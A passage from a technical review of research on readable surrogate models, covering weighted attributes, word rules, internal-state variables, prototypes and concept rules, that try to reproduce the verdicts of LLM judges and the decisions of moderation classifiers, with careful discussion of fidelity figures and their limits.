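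Length also partly predicts people's choices. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users mark the replies that changed their minds. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) found that a model using only word count picked the more persuasive of two replies there 59.25% of the time. A model with 3,205 hand-built features reached 63.75%. But on questions from an academic advice forum, Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 favored longer, more formal comments, while Reddit users favored shorter, more casual ones.

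Apart from Nectar's, most of these labels come from people or benchmarks, so they show only indirectly how well length would predict an LLM judge's verdicts. Cao and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a regression fitted to the judges' own verdicts, using 87 attributes. On average, the weight on verbosity was 0.8 times as large as the typical weight, and the weight on formatting was 0.4 times as large. Length may matter more than its weight suggests, because longer answers usually also contain more detail and examples. These attributes had their own weights, so the regression may have divided the effect of length among them.

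### Eighty-seven attributes

That regression comes from JudgeProfile, the September 2026 study cited earlier for its average fidelity of about 82%. Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets of conversations, summaries and benchmark questions. They had 21 judge models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, pick the better answer in each pair. In separate calls, the judges compared the two answers on each of 87 attributes, such as factual accuracy, logical validity, warmth and humor. The judges made each attribute comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped, for a total of 182.7 million calls.

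For the surrogate, the researchers coded each attribute as +1 if the judge found more of it in answer A both times, −1 if it found more in answer B both times, and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then assigned each attribute a weight. The researchers fitted the regression to four-fifths of a judge's verdicts and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths so that every verdict was used for testing once. They left the two smallest judges out of the main analysis because these models chose the second answer in about 80% of attribute comparisons, whatever the order.

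For the other 19 judges, the surrogates matched 82.2% of verdicts on average, from 71.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B to 87.0% for Gemma-4-31B. Each judge gave its overall verdict on a pair only once, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 18% disagreement is noise. Any two of the 19 judges typically picked the same answer in about 77% of pairs, so a surrogate predicts a judge's verdicts better than another language model typically does.

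The surrogates might do better with more detailed inputs. The current inputs contain only the direction of each difference, so an answer that is slightly clearer counts the same as one that is far clearer. The judges also estimated the size of each difference, but those estimates were not analyzed. Cao and colleagues also point out that a judge may weigh attributes differently depending on the question, which a single set of weights cannot express.

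The average weights look sensible. The largest in magnitude was for harmfulness, at −5.7 times the typical size, followed by the correctness of the final answer (4.3), the quality of the strategy (3.2) and adherence to instructions (2.5). Some individual judges differed from this pattern. Gemma-3-27B's surrogate had a larger weight for empathy than for correctness, and Mistral-Small-24B's had its largest positive weight for formatting.

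Cao and colleagues also replaced each judge's own attribute comparisons with the majority view of all 19 judges. Average fidelity barely changed, at 82.0%. Fidelity fell from 87.0% to 83.5% for Gemma-4-31B but rose from 79.6% to 82.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A surrogate can therefore predict a judge's verdicts well without that judge's own attribute comparisons. The surrogate describes well which kinds of answers the judge picks, but its fidelity is weak evidence that the judge first assesses the attributes and then weighs them.

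These surrogates also take a lot of computation to use. Predicting one verdict from a judge's own comparisons takes 174 calls to the judge, while getting the verdict directly takes one. A separate question is whether a surrogate counts as simple if it uses attributes that only a language model can read. The same question arises for surrogates that consist of written constitutions or voting rules.

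### Different weights, similar predictions

Cao and colleagues checked whether the weights were reproducible by fitting them separately to two halves of each judge's verdicts. After a standard correction for the smaller samples, the reliability of the weights was between 0.911 and 0.986. Different judges' weights correlated at only 0.61 on average. To test whether estimation error could explain this lower figure, the researchers simulated 19 judges with identical true weights. Their fitted weights correlated at 0.94, so most of the variation between the real judges' weights is not estimation error.

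But large differences in weights had little effect on the predictions. When Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, the surrogates' agreement with the verdicts they had been fitted to fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%. This is consistent with Dawes's finding that many sets of weights predict about equally well. Swapping in that model's attribute comparisons instead reduced agreement to 73.9%, but the two swaps differ in size, so the results do not show whether attribute comparisons or weights matter more to a judge. Reproducible weights show that the same fitting procedure gives the same result on new verdicts from the same judge, but a different procedure might divide the weight differently among attributes that usually occur together, such as depth and level of detail.

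The study's second argument that judges have different priorities does not depend on fitted weights. Two judges can agree on how the answers differ and still prefer different ones. In one case, 8 judges preferred the first of two home workout plans and 11 preferred the second. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent comparison found the first more insightful.

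To measure how common this is, Cao and colleagues selected cases in which two judges had both given consistent comparisons on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one of them. The judges still picked different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% of cases in which they disagreed on at least one attribute. The result depends heavily on the number of attributes required:

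| Minimum number of shared attributes, all in agreement | Different winners |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20.8% |
| 10 | 18.4% |
| 20 | 14.5% |
| 30 | 10.9% |
| 40 | 7.5% |

Stricter thresholds also select different answer pairs, probably ones with clearer differences, so the decline has more than one possible cause. But even at 20 attributes, the two judges may disagree on some of the other 67, or on how large the differences are. Noise can also lead judges to pick different winners. If two judges had identical priorities but each departed from its usual verdict on 5% of pairs, they would disagree 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of the time. The 14.5% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often the judges disagree in these cases because of different priorities alone.

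Cao and colleagues call the agreement on attributes a "hidden consensus". Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that both had made consistently. Without the consistency requirement, they agreed on 69.5%. Agreement was also lower on some of the most important attributes. When all 21 judges were included, pairs that picked different winners agreed only 66.0% of the time on which final answer was more correct, and 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy. Many split verdicts may therefore come from disagreement about which answer is right rather than from different priorities.

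### Features drawn from text embeddings

A list of 87 attributes contains only what its designers thought of, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues searched for features automatically. They recorded the judgments of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of answers from three datasets of human preferences. They removed questions with an objectively correct answer, because correctness would dominate those judgments and their methods were unlikely to detect it.

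Another model turned each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning. Wedgwood and colleagues then extracted 32 features in five ways, several of which used a sparse autoencoder. This small neural network learns to convert a list of numbers, such as the difference between two embeddings, into values for a fixed set of features, and to reconstruct the list from those values. It may use only a few features for any one input (here about four), which makes each feature more likely to represent one recognizable difference, such as answering a request versus refusing it.

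The researchers showed GPT-5.1 the five pairs on which a feature was strongest and asked it to describe what the feature meant. GPT-5 mini then received 100 other pairs and picked the answer in each that better fitted the description. The description passed if these picks matched the feature more often than chance could plausibly explain, a modest standard that about two correct picks out of three would meet. A logistic regression on all 32 features then predicted each judge's verdicts.

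| Source of the 32 features | Features with a validated description | AUC across the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Main directions of variation in the answer differences | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the answer differences | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Most predictive features of a larger sparse autoencoder | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Network trained on the verdicts, main directions | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
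| Network trained on the verdicts, sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

The most readable features therefore predicted the verdicts only a little better than chance (an AUC of 0.5). Even that result used all 32 features, including the 14 without a validated description. The last two methods predicted much better because they took their features from a neural network that had already learned to predict the verdicts. But at most six of those features had a description that passed the test, so a person could read only a small part of the surrogate.

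Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the gap to nonlinearity, meaning that the verdicts depend on the embeddings in ways a weighted sum cannot express. Another possible reason is that the trained network also received the prompt, while the other methods received only the difference between the answers. Without the prompt, their features cannot represent that a short answer may be better for a quick factual question but worse for a request for a detailed plan.

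A surrogate with low fidelity can still reveal a judge's tendencies. Wedgwood and colleagues estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length. All three judges favored answers about concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people had the opposite preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were also about six percentage points less favorable than people to answers that fulfilled inappropriate or harmful requests. These are average effects, and each may help little in predicting a particular verdict.

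### A judge's own rubric scores

If a judge scores each answer on a list of criteria before giving its verdict, those scores should predict the verdict well. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared models' answers with those of a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict, all in the same response. The researchers converted everything to a scale from 1 to 5 and fitted

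oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + … + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ

Here oᵢ is the overall score in judgment i, the f's are the scores on the five criteria, the β's are weights and εᵢ is the remainder. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, and defined the judge's "schematic adherence" as the higher of the two R² values.

| Judge | R² |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
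| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

The squares and products added only about two to four percentage points, so simple interactions between the criteria do not explain the low figures. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not follow their own rubric. However, their prompt told the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of question. A judge that followed this instruction would give correctness more weight for a mathematics problem and style more weight for a poem. One set of weights for all 500 questions would then fit poorly even if the judge applied the rubric perfectly. Random variation also lowers R². So do responses from which a program could not extract a verdict, because the researchers counted these as "no preference".

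*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), a later paper from the same group, treats the whole unexplained part as a form of bias. It defines a judge's sensitivity to this bias as √(1 − R²), which is 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Its method then compresses the judge's scores and adds random noise in proportion to a limit on how far bias may move them. This may be a reasonable precaution for a benchmark, but it counts sensible changes of weight between questions as bias.

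The weights are also hard to interpret. The rank correlations between most criteria were above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished correctness from completeness or style. When two features correlate at 0.93, the standard errors of their weights are about 2.7 times as large as they would be if the features were uncorrelated. Weight can then shift between correctness and style with little effect on the regression's predictions.

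Averaging over many judgments hides most of these problems. Arena-Hard Auto converts verdicts into Elo ratings, which rank models by their wins and losses. When Feuer and colleagues ran the regression on the ratings from GPT-4o-mini's judgments instead of on the individual judgments, R² rose from 0.74 to 0.998. A surrogate can therefore reproduce a leaderboard almost exactly while missing about a quarter of the variation in individual judgments.

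A rubric may make a judge harder to predict. Cao and colleagues gave four judges a rubric with the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels. The judges became more accurate, but their earlier attribute comparisons predicted their new verdicts less well, with fidelity falling by 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points for all four.

### Judges of student essays

Arnaudo and colleagues obtained much higher fidelity with a surrogate that learns a score for every text. They used 100 essays by English learners and 100 persuasive essays by school students, and formed 2,000 pairs from each set, with every essay in 40 pairs. The four judges were small, fast models from different developers: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each pair, a judge picked the better essay, then listed the qualities in which it was stronger. Another language model grouped these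 qualities into features such as vocabulary and control of the thesis. After a reliability check, 6 to 16 features remained for each judge and essay set.

The surrogate gives each essay a score on each feature. It predicts that the first essay wins with probability

σ(Σₖ (Sᵢₖ − Sⱼₖ) + β)

where Sᵢₖ and Sⱼₖ are the scores of the first and second essay on feature k, and β is the judge's preference for the essay in first position. The size of β reached 2.6 for one judge. With two equally good essays, such a judge would pick the one in its favored position 93% of the time.

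Arnaudo and colleagues tested the predictions on comparisons they had not used for fitting. The Brier skill, a skill score like Burger's but with a constant prediction of 50% as the reference, was between 0.72 and 0.85. The constant prediction has a mean squared error of 0.25, so the surrogates' mean squared errors were between 0.0375 and 0.07. The probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that essays with a predicted 80% chance of winning won about 80% of the time. If the calibration were perfect, the share of verdicts that the surrogates predict wrongly would lie between the mean squared error and twice that amount, so they would match between about 86% and 96% of verdicts.

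This test is less demanding than it appears. The surrogate's verdict depends only on the sum of each essay's scores, so a surrogate with one overall score per essay and no features would have the same form. The judge had also compared each essay in the test with others about 32 times in the data used for fitting. The high fidelity shows that the judges rank these essays consistently, but not that vocabulary or control of the thesis determines the ranking.

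How the total is divided among features depends largely on the reasons the judges gave after their verdicts. The surrogates predicted which reasons a judge would cite only slightly better than predictions based on the judge's general habits, with a skill between 0.03 and 0.23. In the earlier experiment on choices between described options, models often named attributes other than the ones that most affected their choices, so the judges' reasons may be unreliable too.

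### Why the figures differ

Part of the spread comes from the use of different measures. For a rough comparison, all of them can be converted into agreement rates. If a surrogate's scores for the two possible verdicts follow bell curves of equal width, and both verdicts are equally common, an AUC of 0.61 corresponds to about 58% agreement and an AUC of 0.84 to about 76%. For R², if the predicted and actual scores jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, they fall on the same side of the average with probability

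1/2 + arcsin(√R²)/π

This gives about 60% for an R² of 0.10 and 83% for an R² of 0.74.

| Inputs to the surrogate | Reported fidelity | Approximate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Most readable embedding features | AUC 0.61–0.66 | 58–61% |
| Embedding features from a network trained on the verdicts | AUC 0.81–0.84 | 73–76% |
| Five rubric scores | R² 0.10–0.74 | 60–83% |
| 87 attributes | 72–87% agreement | 72–87% |
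| Scores fitted to each essay | Brier skill 0.72–0.85 | 86–96% |

The remaining differences reflect more than how predictable the judges are, since results for the same judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, differed between two of the studies. In Feuer and colleagues' study, its five rubric scores explained at most 29% of the variation in its overall scores, which corresponds to about 68% agreement. In Cao and colleagues' study, the surrogate with 87 attributes matched 82.4% of its verdicts. Cao and colleagues also asked about each attribute in a separate call and kept only comparisons where the verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped. They excluded ties and unreadable verdicts, which Feuer and colleagues counted as middle scores.

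Noise in the verdicts cannot explain why the readable embedding features did poorly either. The three judges in that study agreed with one another on about 82% of pairs, so another judge's verdict was a far better predictor than the 32 features. The features lacked information that was in the answers. Some of it may have been too specific for an embedding to capture, and some may have depended on the prompt. Removing questions with a correct answer probably also lowered fidelity, since correctness had one of the largest weights in JudgeProfile.

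The essay surrogates take their scores from the judge's earlier verdicts on the same essays, so they have no scores for a new essay until a language model has rated it or compared it with essays that already have scores. The other surrogates can predict a verdict on two answers the judge has never compared, provided someone measures the answers' features.

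## Classification and content moderation

When a language model classifies a single text, the simplest features for a surrogate are the words in the text. A filter that looks for certain words is easy to read and takes little compute to run. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely such a filter can copy a language model on six yes-or-no tasks. They made six classifiers by fine-tuning a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on labeled examples of each task. They then fitted a weighted sum of 16 words to each classifier's decisions.

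The word rules matched 71.7% of the classifiers' decisions on average, ranging widely across tasks. They matched 92.3% of decisions on spam text messages but 61.0% on toxic comments, where a baseline of always giving the classifier's more common answer would have matched 57.2%. The classifiers pick whichever label has the higher score, so they always label the same text the same way and a perfect surrogate would match 100% of decisions. The word rule closes 85% of the gap between the baseline and 100% for spam, but only 9% for toxicity. Longer word lists helped little, and rules with 32 words still matched only 57% to 75% of decisions on toxicity, film reviews and the sentiment of tweets.

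A likely reason is that spam messages repeat a few telltale words, such as "click" and "cash", while people can insult each other in many different ways.

### Rules over a model's internal states

J-Miner, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, replaces the words in the text with words that it reads from the classifier's internal states. A language model processes a text in layers, and in each layer it computes a list of numbers for every position in the text. J-Miner turns these numbers into a rule in four steps:

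1. At each position in the text and in each of the classifier's last ten layers, it converts the internal state into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary and keeps the three words with the highest scores.
2. It drops words that appear in the prompt or name the labels, such as "toxic". Each remaining word becomes a yes-or-no variable, which is "yes" if the word came up anywhere while the model processed the text.
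3. It discards variables that are "yes" for fewer than 3% of texts and ranks the rest by Δ = |π₁ − π₀|. Here π₁ is how often the variable is "yes" among texts that the classifier labels toxic, and π₀ is how often it is "yes" among the others.
4. It takes the K variables with the largest Δ and fits a logistic regression to the classifier's decisions.

Suppose the variable "hate" is "yes" for 60% of the comments that the classifier labels toxic and 10% of the others. Then Δ, the difference between these rates, is 0.5. If both labels are equally common, the best rule using this variable alone matches 1/2 + Δ/2, or 75%, of the classifier's decisions.

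Gao and colleagues define a rule's decision distortion as the probability that its output differs from the classifier's:

ε = Pr[g(c(X)) ≠ f(X)]

Here f is the classifier, c(X) is the list of variables for text X, and g is the rule. Fidelity is 1 − ε, the ordinary agreement rate. On held-out texts, it rose with the number of variables as follows:

| Variables | Average of six tasks | Toxicity | Sarcasm |
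|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 81.1% | 86.0% | 63.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 88.8% | 69.5% |
| 8 | 87.1% | 88.5% | 71.8% |
| 16 | 88.8% | 90.5% | 75.0% |
| 32 | 89.9% | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| 64 | 91.3% | 90.8% | 82.8% |

For toxicity, four variables do nearly as well as 64. For sarcasm, fidelity keeps improving as variables are added, which suggests that the evidence is spread over many weak signals. Finding the smallest set of variables that reaches a given fidelity is NP-hard in general, but Gao and colleagues could check every rule with one or two variables. They proved that 90% fidelity on the texts used for fitting needs one variable for spam, two for toxicity and three for formality. The other three tasks need at least three.

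Rules made of "and", "or" and "not" with at most five variables matched 86.0% of decisions on average and 89.5% for toxicity. Results were similar for other small classifiers. Across six models from four families, 16-variable rules matched between 85.0% and 92.0% of toxicity decisions.

J-Miner's advantage nearly disappeared on a harder moderation task, in which the classifier labeled posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The 16 internal variables matched 66.0% of its decisions, and 16 ordinary words matched 65.3%.

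### What the internal variables mean

The variables are harder to interpret than their names suggest. The word behind an active variable appeared in the text in only 9.8% of cases, and in only 1.5% for toxicity. In the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", for instance, the variable "amazing" was active at the word "soooo". A moderator who learns that "hate" counts toward toxicity therefore cannot tell from a comment whether that variable will be active. Outsiders also cannot compute the variables for closed models.

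Gao and colleagues tested whether the variables identify words that influence the classifier's decisions. For each decision, they took the variable that contributed most and deleted the words where it had come up. In one toxic comment, "hate" had come up at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words changed the classifier's decision to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" did not. Across the toxicity comments they could test, the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction 59% of the time, compared with 38% after random deletions. The variables therefore do locate influential words, but the predicted direction was often wrong.

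Much of the fidelity also arises because the classifiers are usually right. Gao and colleagues refitted the weights on the same variables, using the correct labels instead of the classifiers' decisions. The new rules matched 88.7% of the decisions, almost the same share as before. The 281 held-out texts that the classifiers got wrong are a better test, because a surrogate can match those decisions only by making the same mistake. The original rules reproduced 66.2% of the mistakes, the rules fitted to the correct labels 63.7%, and the word rules 50.9%. The internal variables contain some information about the classifiers' particular errors, but fitting the weights to the classifiers' own decisions improves the match very little.

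### Running the rules from the text alone

Gao and colleagues also ran the rules without the classifier. They trained a text reader, a language model with 33 million parameters, to predict the 16 variables from the text, and applied the same fixed rule to its predictions. Average fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, even though the reader makes mistakes. For toxicity, it fell slightly, from 90.5% to 89.0%.

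The reader predicted all 16 variables correctly for only 18% of texts and got about 3.7 wrong per text on average. Many of these errors are harmless because the rule compares a weighted sum of the variables with a threshold, and its decision changes only if the errors push the sum across that threshold. This happened in about 12% of texts. The change corrected a mismatch with the classifier in 7.0% of all texts and created one in 4.8%.

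The corrections outnumber the new mismatches because the reader's errors tend to favor the classifier's verdict. For the tweet about "twilight", the reader missed "amazing" and wrongly reported seven extra variables that count as negative. These errors lowered the rule's score from −2.3 to −8.8, making the correct prediction more secure but the list of reasons less accurate.

The effect was stronger with a second reader, which Gao and colleagues also trained to predict the verdict. Fidelity rose to 93.3%, while F1, which measures how well the reader recovered the variables (1 is perfect), fell from 0.686 to 0.655. The same small model reached 92.8% when it copied the verdicts directly, without any variables or rule. Running the rules from text therefore loses little or no fidelity, but it weakens their connection to the internal states that were supposed to explain the decisions. This supports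 the critics' argument that a surrogate can match decisions more closely while giving a less accurate account of the reasons for them.

### Prototype sentences

A whole sentence is often easier to understand than a list of words. ProtoSurE, which Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025) present in *Learning to Explain*, compares each sentence of a text with a set of typical sentences, called prototypes. A neural network first turns every sentence into an embedding h. Each prototype p is also an embedding, and the surrogate's score for a class is

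Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ · cos(hᵢ, pₖ)

where i runs over the sentences, k runs over the prototypes, and wₖ is the weight of prototype k for that class. In Wei and colleagues' example, a hotel review contains a sentence about a spotless room. Its similarity to a prototype about cleanliness is 0.92, and that prototype's weight for "positive" is 0.95, so it adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45. The total of 2.02 is well above the negative score, and the surrogate predicts a positive label.

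The researchers fitted the surrogates to the decisions of four open-weight language models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, using about 2,000 decisions for each model and dataset. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film and hotel reviews, to sort encyclopedia entries into four topics, and to sort consumer complaints into four financial products. The surrogates had between 10 and 100 prototypes. On average they matched 89.58% of decisions, with a range from 70.2% to 98.7%:

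| Target model | Film reviews | Hotel reviews | Encyclopedia | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 98.4% | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 90.7% | 70.2% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 98.6% | 94.7% | 87.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | 98.7% | 87.0% | 84.4% |

The smallest target model was the hardest to copy on every task. It is also the only one of the four not trained to follow instructions, so its answers may have been more erratic, which would limit how closely any surrogate could match them.

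Wei and colleagues do not report how often each model gave its most common answer, so it is unclear how well a surrogate would match the model by always predicting that answer. If the labels in the four-topic task were evenly spread, this baseline would be about 25%, and a 91% match would be a much stronger result than in a two-way task. High fidelity on hotel reviews may also reflect only agreement on obviously positive reviews. None of the four tasks involves moderation.

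Deleting sentences gives some evidence beyond the surrogate's agreement with the language model. When Wei and colleagues removed the sentence that the surrogate ranked as most important, the language model changed its decision 18.7% of the time. Removing the sentence chosen by the best rival method, which uses the model's internal gradients, changed the decision 15.8% of the time. These figures are low partly because most reviews contain several sentences that support the same decision.

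The surrogate's main weakness is that it scores every sentence separately and ignores their order. It cannot capture how a second sentence reverses the meaning of the first, as in "The staff promised a quiet room. We never got one." The same problem arises in content moderation whenever someone quotes an insult to object to it.

### Reasons for and against a moderation decision

Moderation policies usually refer to concepts such as "threats" or "medical advice" rather than particular words. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, therefore built surrogates from concepts. They built surrogates for IBM's Granite Guardian (5 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama Guard (8 billion). Both are guard models, which are language models that check whether a text is harmful.

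CLoVE, the first half of the method, explains one decision at a time. A separate language model writes arguments for both "harmful" and "harmless" and condenses them into short concepts. LIME then finds the words that most influenced the guard model, and another language model discards every concept that these words do not support. In one example, a guard model wrongly flags the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" CLoVE attributes the flag to "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and the "genuine inquiry". The concepts that favor "harmless" show whoever wrote the policy which exception is missing.

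GloVE combines many such explanations into one set of rules. It represents each concept as a point in a network and links concepts that opposed each other in the same decision. It then groups concepts with similar meanings, and a language model proposes several names for each group. GloVE uses a program that estimates whether one statement implies another to find the name that covers the most concepts, then merges those concepts under that name. It repeats this process, shrinking the network until it yields rules such as "harmful if the text contains violence, despite a fictional setting".

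Such a rule applies only if the text contains the main concept and at least one opposing concept. The word "despite" therefore adds a condition for the prediction, though a reader could easily mistake it for an exception. Concepts with no opposing concept get a simpler rule.

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to influential words. Averaged over seven datasets, GloVE's rules matched 85% of Granite Guardian's decisions and GELPE's matched 52%. For Llama Guard, GloVE's rules matched 78% and GELPE's matched 80%.

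These averages are hard to interpret because three of the datasets consist mostly or entirely of harmful requests. If a guard model flags nearly all of them, a surrogate that calls everything harmful will match it almost perfectly, and one that misses many harmful texts will do very badly. On these three datasets, GELPE matched only 22% to 61% of Granite Guardian's decisions. The four datasets that mix harmful and harmless texts allow a fairer comparison:

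| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

On XSTest, concepts described Llama Guard better than words did, although agreement rates alone don't show this. GloVE, which uses concepts, had an F1 score of 0.66, compared with only 0.08 for GELPE, which uses words. F1 is low when a surrogate misses most of the texts that the target flags, so GELPE reached 63% agreement mainly by calling almost everything harmless.

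Individual figures are also uncertain by several points. For Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod, another comparison in the same paper puts GloVE at 74% instead of 83%. For one dataset, the paper reports 95% agreement and an F1 of 0.99, but these cannot describe the same decisions because 95% agreement allows an F1 of at most about 0.98.

### Whether people could use the rules

A readable surrogate should help people predict the target model's decisions. To test this, Gajcin et al. recruited 18 of their colleagues and gave half of them GloVE's rules and the other half GELPE's. Each person then predicted a guard model's decisions on 10 prompts from XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

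People given GloVE's rules made correct predictions 60% of the time and people given GELPE's rules 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With about 90 predictions in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 14 percentage points even if all predictions are independent, so the study could not have detected a modest benefit. The study also had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either set of rules helped.

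Participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful (p = 0.04), but Gajcin and colleagues conclude that people struggled to understand the rules despite their high fidelity. This suggests that fidelity is a poor measure of how much readers learn from a surrogate.

### Comparing the figures

The table compares the agreement rates from the three studies. The baseline is the share of decisions that a constant answer would match.

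| Study | Task and target | Surrogate | Baseline | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Six yes-or-no tasks, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B | 16 words | 54% | 72% |
| Gao and colleagues | Same | 16 internal variables | 54% | 89% |
| Gao and colleagues | Toxic comments, same model | 16 words | 57% | 61% |
| Gao and colleagues | Same | 16 internal variables | 57% | 91% |
| Gao and colleagues | Three-way hate speech, same model | 16 internal variables | 48% | 66% |
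| Wei and colleagues | Sentiment and topics, four open models | 10–100 prototype sentences | Not reported | 90% |
| Gajcin and colleagues | Harmful texts (four mixed datasets), Granite Guardian | Word-based tree | Not reported | 63% |
| Gajcin and colleagues | Same | Concept rules | Not reported | 78% |
| Gajcin and colleagues | Same texts, Llama Guard | Word-based tree | Not reported | 66% |
| Gajcin and colleagues | Same | Concept rules | Not reported | 65% |

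Surrogates that a person could apply by looking for words matched between 61% and 66% of moderation decisions. The 91% match on toxic comments required variables from inside the model. These results come from different targets and texts, but Gao and colleagues also compared the two kinds of surrogate on the same comments and found a gap of almost 30 points.

The table lacks the figures a platform would most want, because neither study fitted a word-level surrogate to a large general-purpose model of 2026 deciding which posts to remove. The word-level results describe small fine-tuned classifiers and two guard models. Gao and colleagues also used test sets with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, whereas most posts on most forums are harmless. A result of 61% on a balanced test set could therefore be higher or lower on a real forum.

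### The factors a model says it used

LAMP, another kind of local surrogate, uses the model's own stated reasons as features. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *LAMP*. They asked a language model for the probability that a text belonged to a class, together with five reasons and a number for how important each one was. After ten rounds of this, the model condensed the resulting 50 reasons into five factors, such as the tone of a review. The researchers then changed the importance numbers slightly at random, sent them back with the same text and asked for a new probability. After about 50 repetitions, they fitted

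p = β₁w₁ + … + β₅w₅

where p is the probability, each w is the importance of a factor, and each β measures how strongly that factor moves the probability.

The targets were GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. The average R² across the four models was between 0.26 and 0.42 for film reviews, between 0.21 and 0.38 for prompts that only sound harmful, and between 0.16 and 0.23 for hate speech. These values are low, and five weights fitted to about 50 answers would reach an R² of about 0.10 even if the answers were pure noise. The R² values concern small changes in probability around a single text, so they are not comparable with the agreement rates in the table.

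Chen and colleagues attribute the low values to the models' confidence. If a model is almost certain that a text is hateful, changing the importance of one factor hardly affects its answer, so there is little variation to capture. Consistent with this, R² for GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews was 0.59 when the probability lay between 20% and 80%, and 0.39 when it was more extreme. In 466 of 529 fits, a statistical test also showed no evidence against a linear relationship, although such a test often misses curvature when the data are noisy.

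Local surrogates based on single words did no worse by this measure. Their R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 and was higher than LAMP's in seven of the twelve combinations of model and task. However, they had many more features to fit with.

In a more demanding test, Chen and colleagues had the texts rewritten to strengthen or weaken certain factors. The target model rated the factors in each new text, and the surrogate used those ratings to predict the model's new probability. For hate speech, the mean squared error was between 0.004 and 0.072, compared with 0.17 to 0.23 for always predicting 50%. That baseline is weak because the model is usually confident. The model's probability for the original text would be harder to beat, since the rewritten texts stayed close to the originals, but Chen and colleagues did not include it among the six alternatives they tried.

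It is also unclear what the weights describe. The researchers changed the importance numbers in the prompt but not the text, so a model may have just followed the hint that a factor now mattered more. The test would then measure how the model responds to instructions about its reasons, which may have little to do with how it originally classified the text.

### The word "you" as a sign of toxicity

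A surrogate can only use cues that someone has thought to record, and a moderation team could easily overlook how often a comment says "you". In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million comments from news sites, each with toxicity votes from several people. Among comments that most raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar form of address, and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same groups.

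Yue and Vance also tested changing only the pronouns. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". This is direct evidence that the pronoun affects the decision.

People address each other more often deep in a thread, so the bias made toxicity seem to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies in Haiku's labels, while it fell by 0.12 points in the human labels. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise. All seven language models in the study flagged too many comments containing "you" as toxic. Haiku did so on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, but not in conversations with chatbots.

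In Yue and Vance's data, Haiku flagged 22% of the comments, so a surrogate that flags nothing would match it 78% of the time. When Haiku labeled a sample again later, only 2.4% of its decisions changed, which puts the highest agreement a surrogate could reach between 97.6% and 98.8%. Noise in Haiku's labels would therefore account for very few of a surrogate's disagreements with it.

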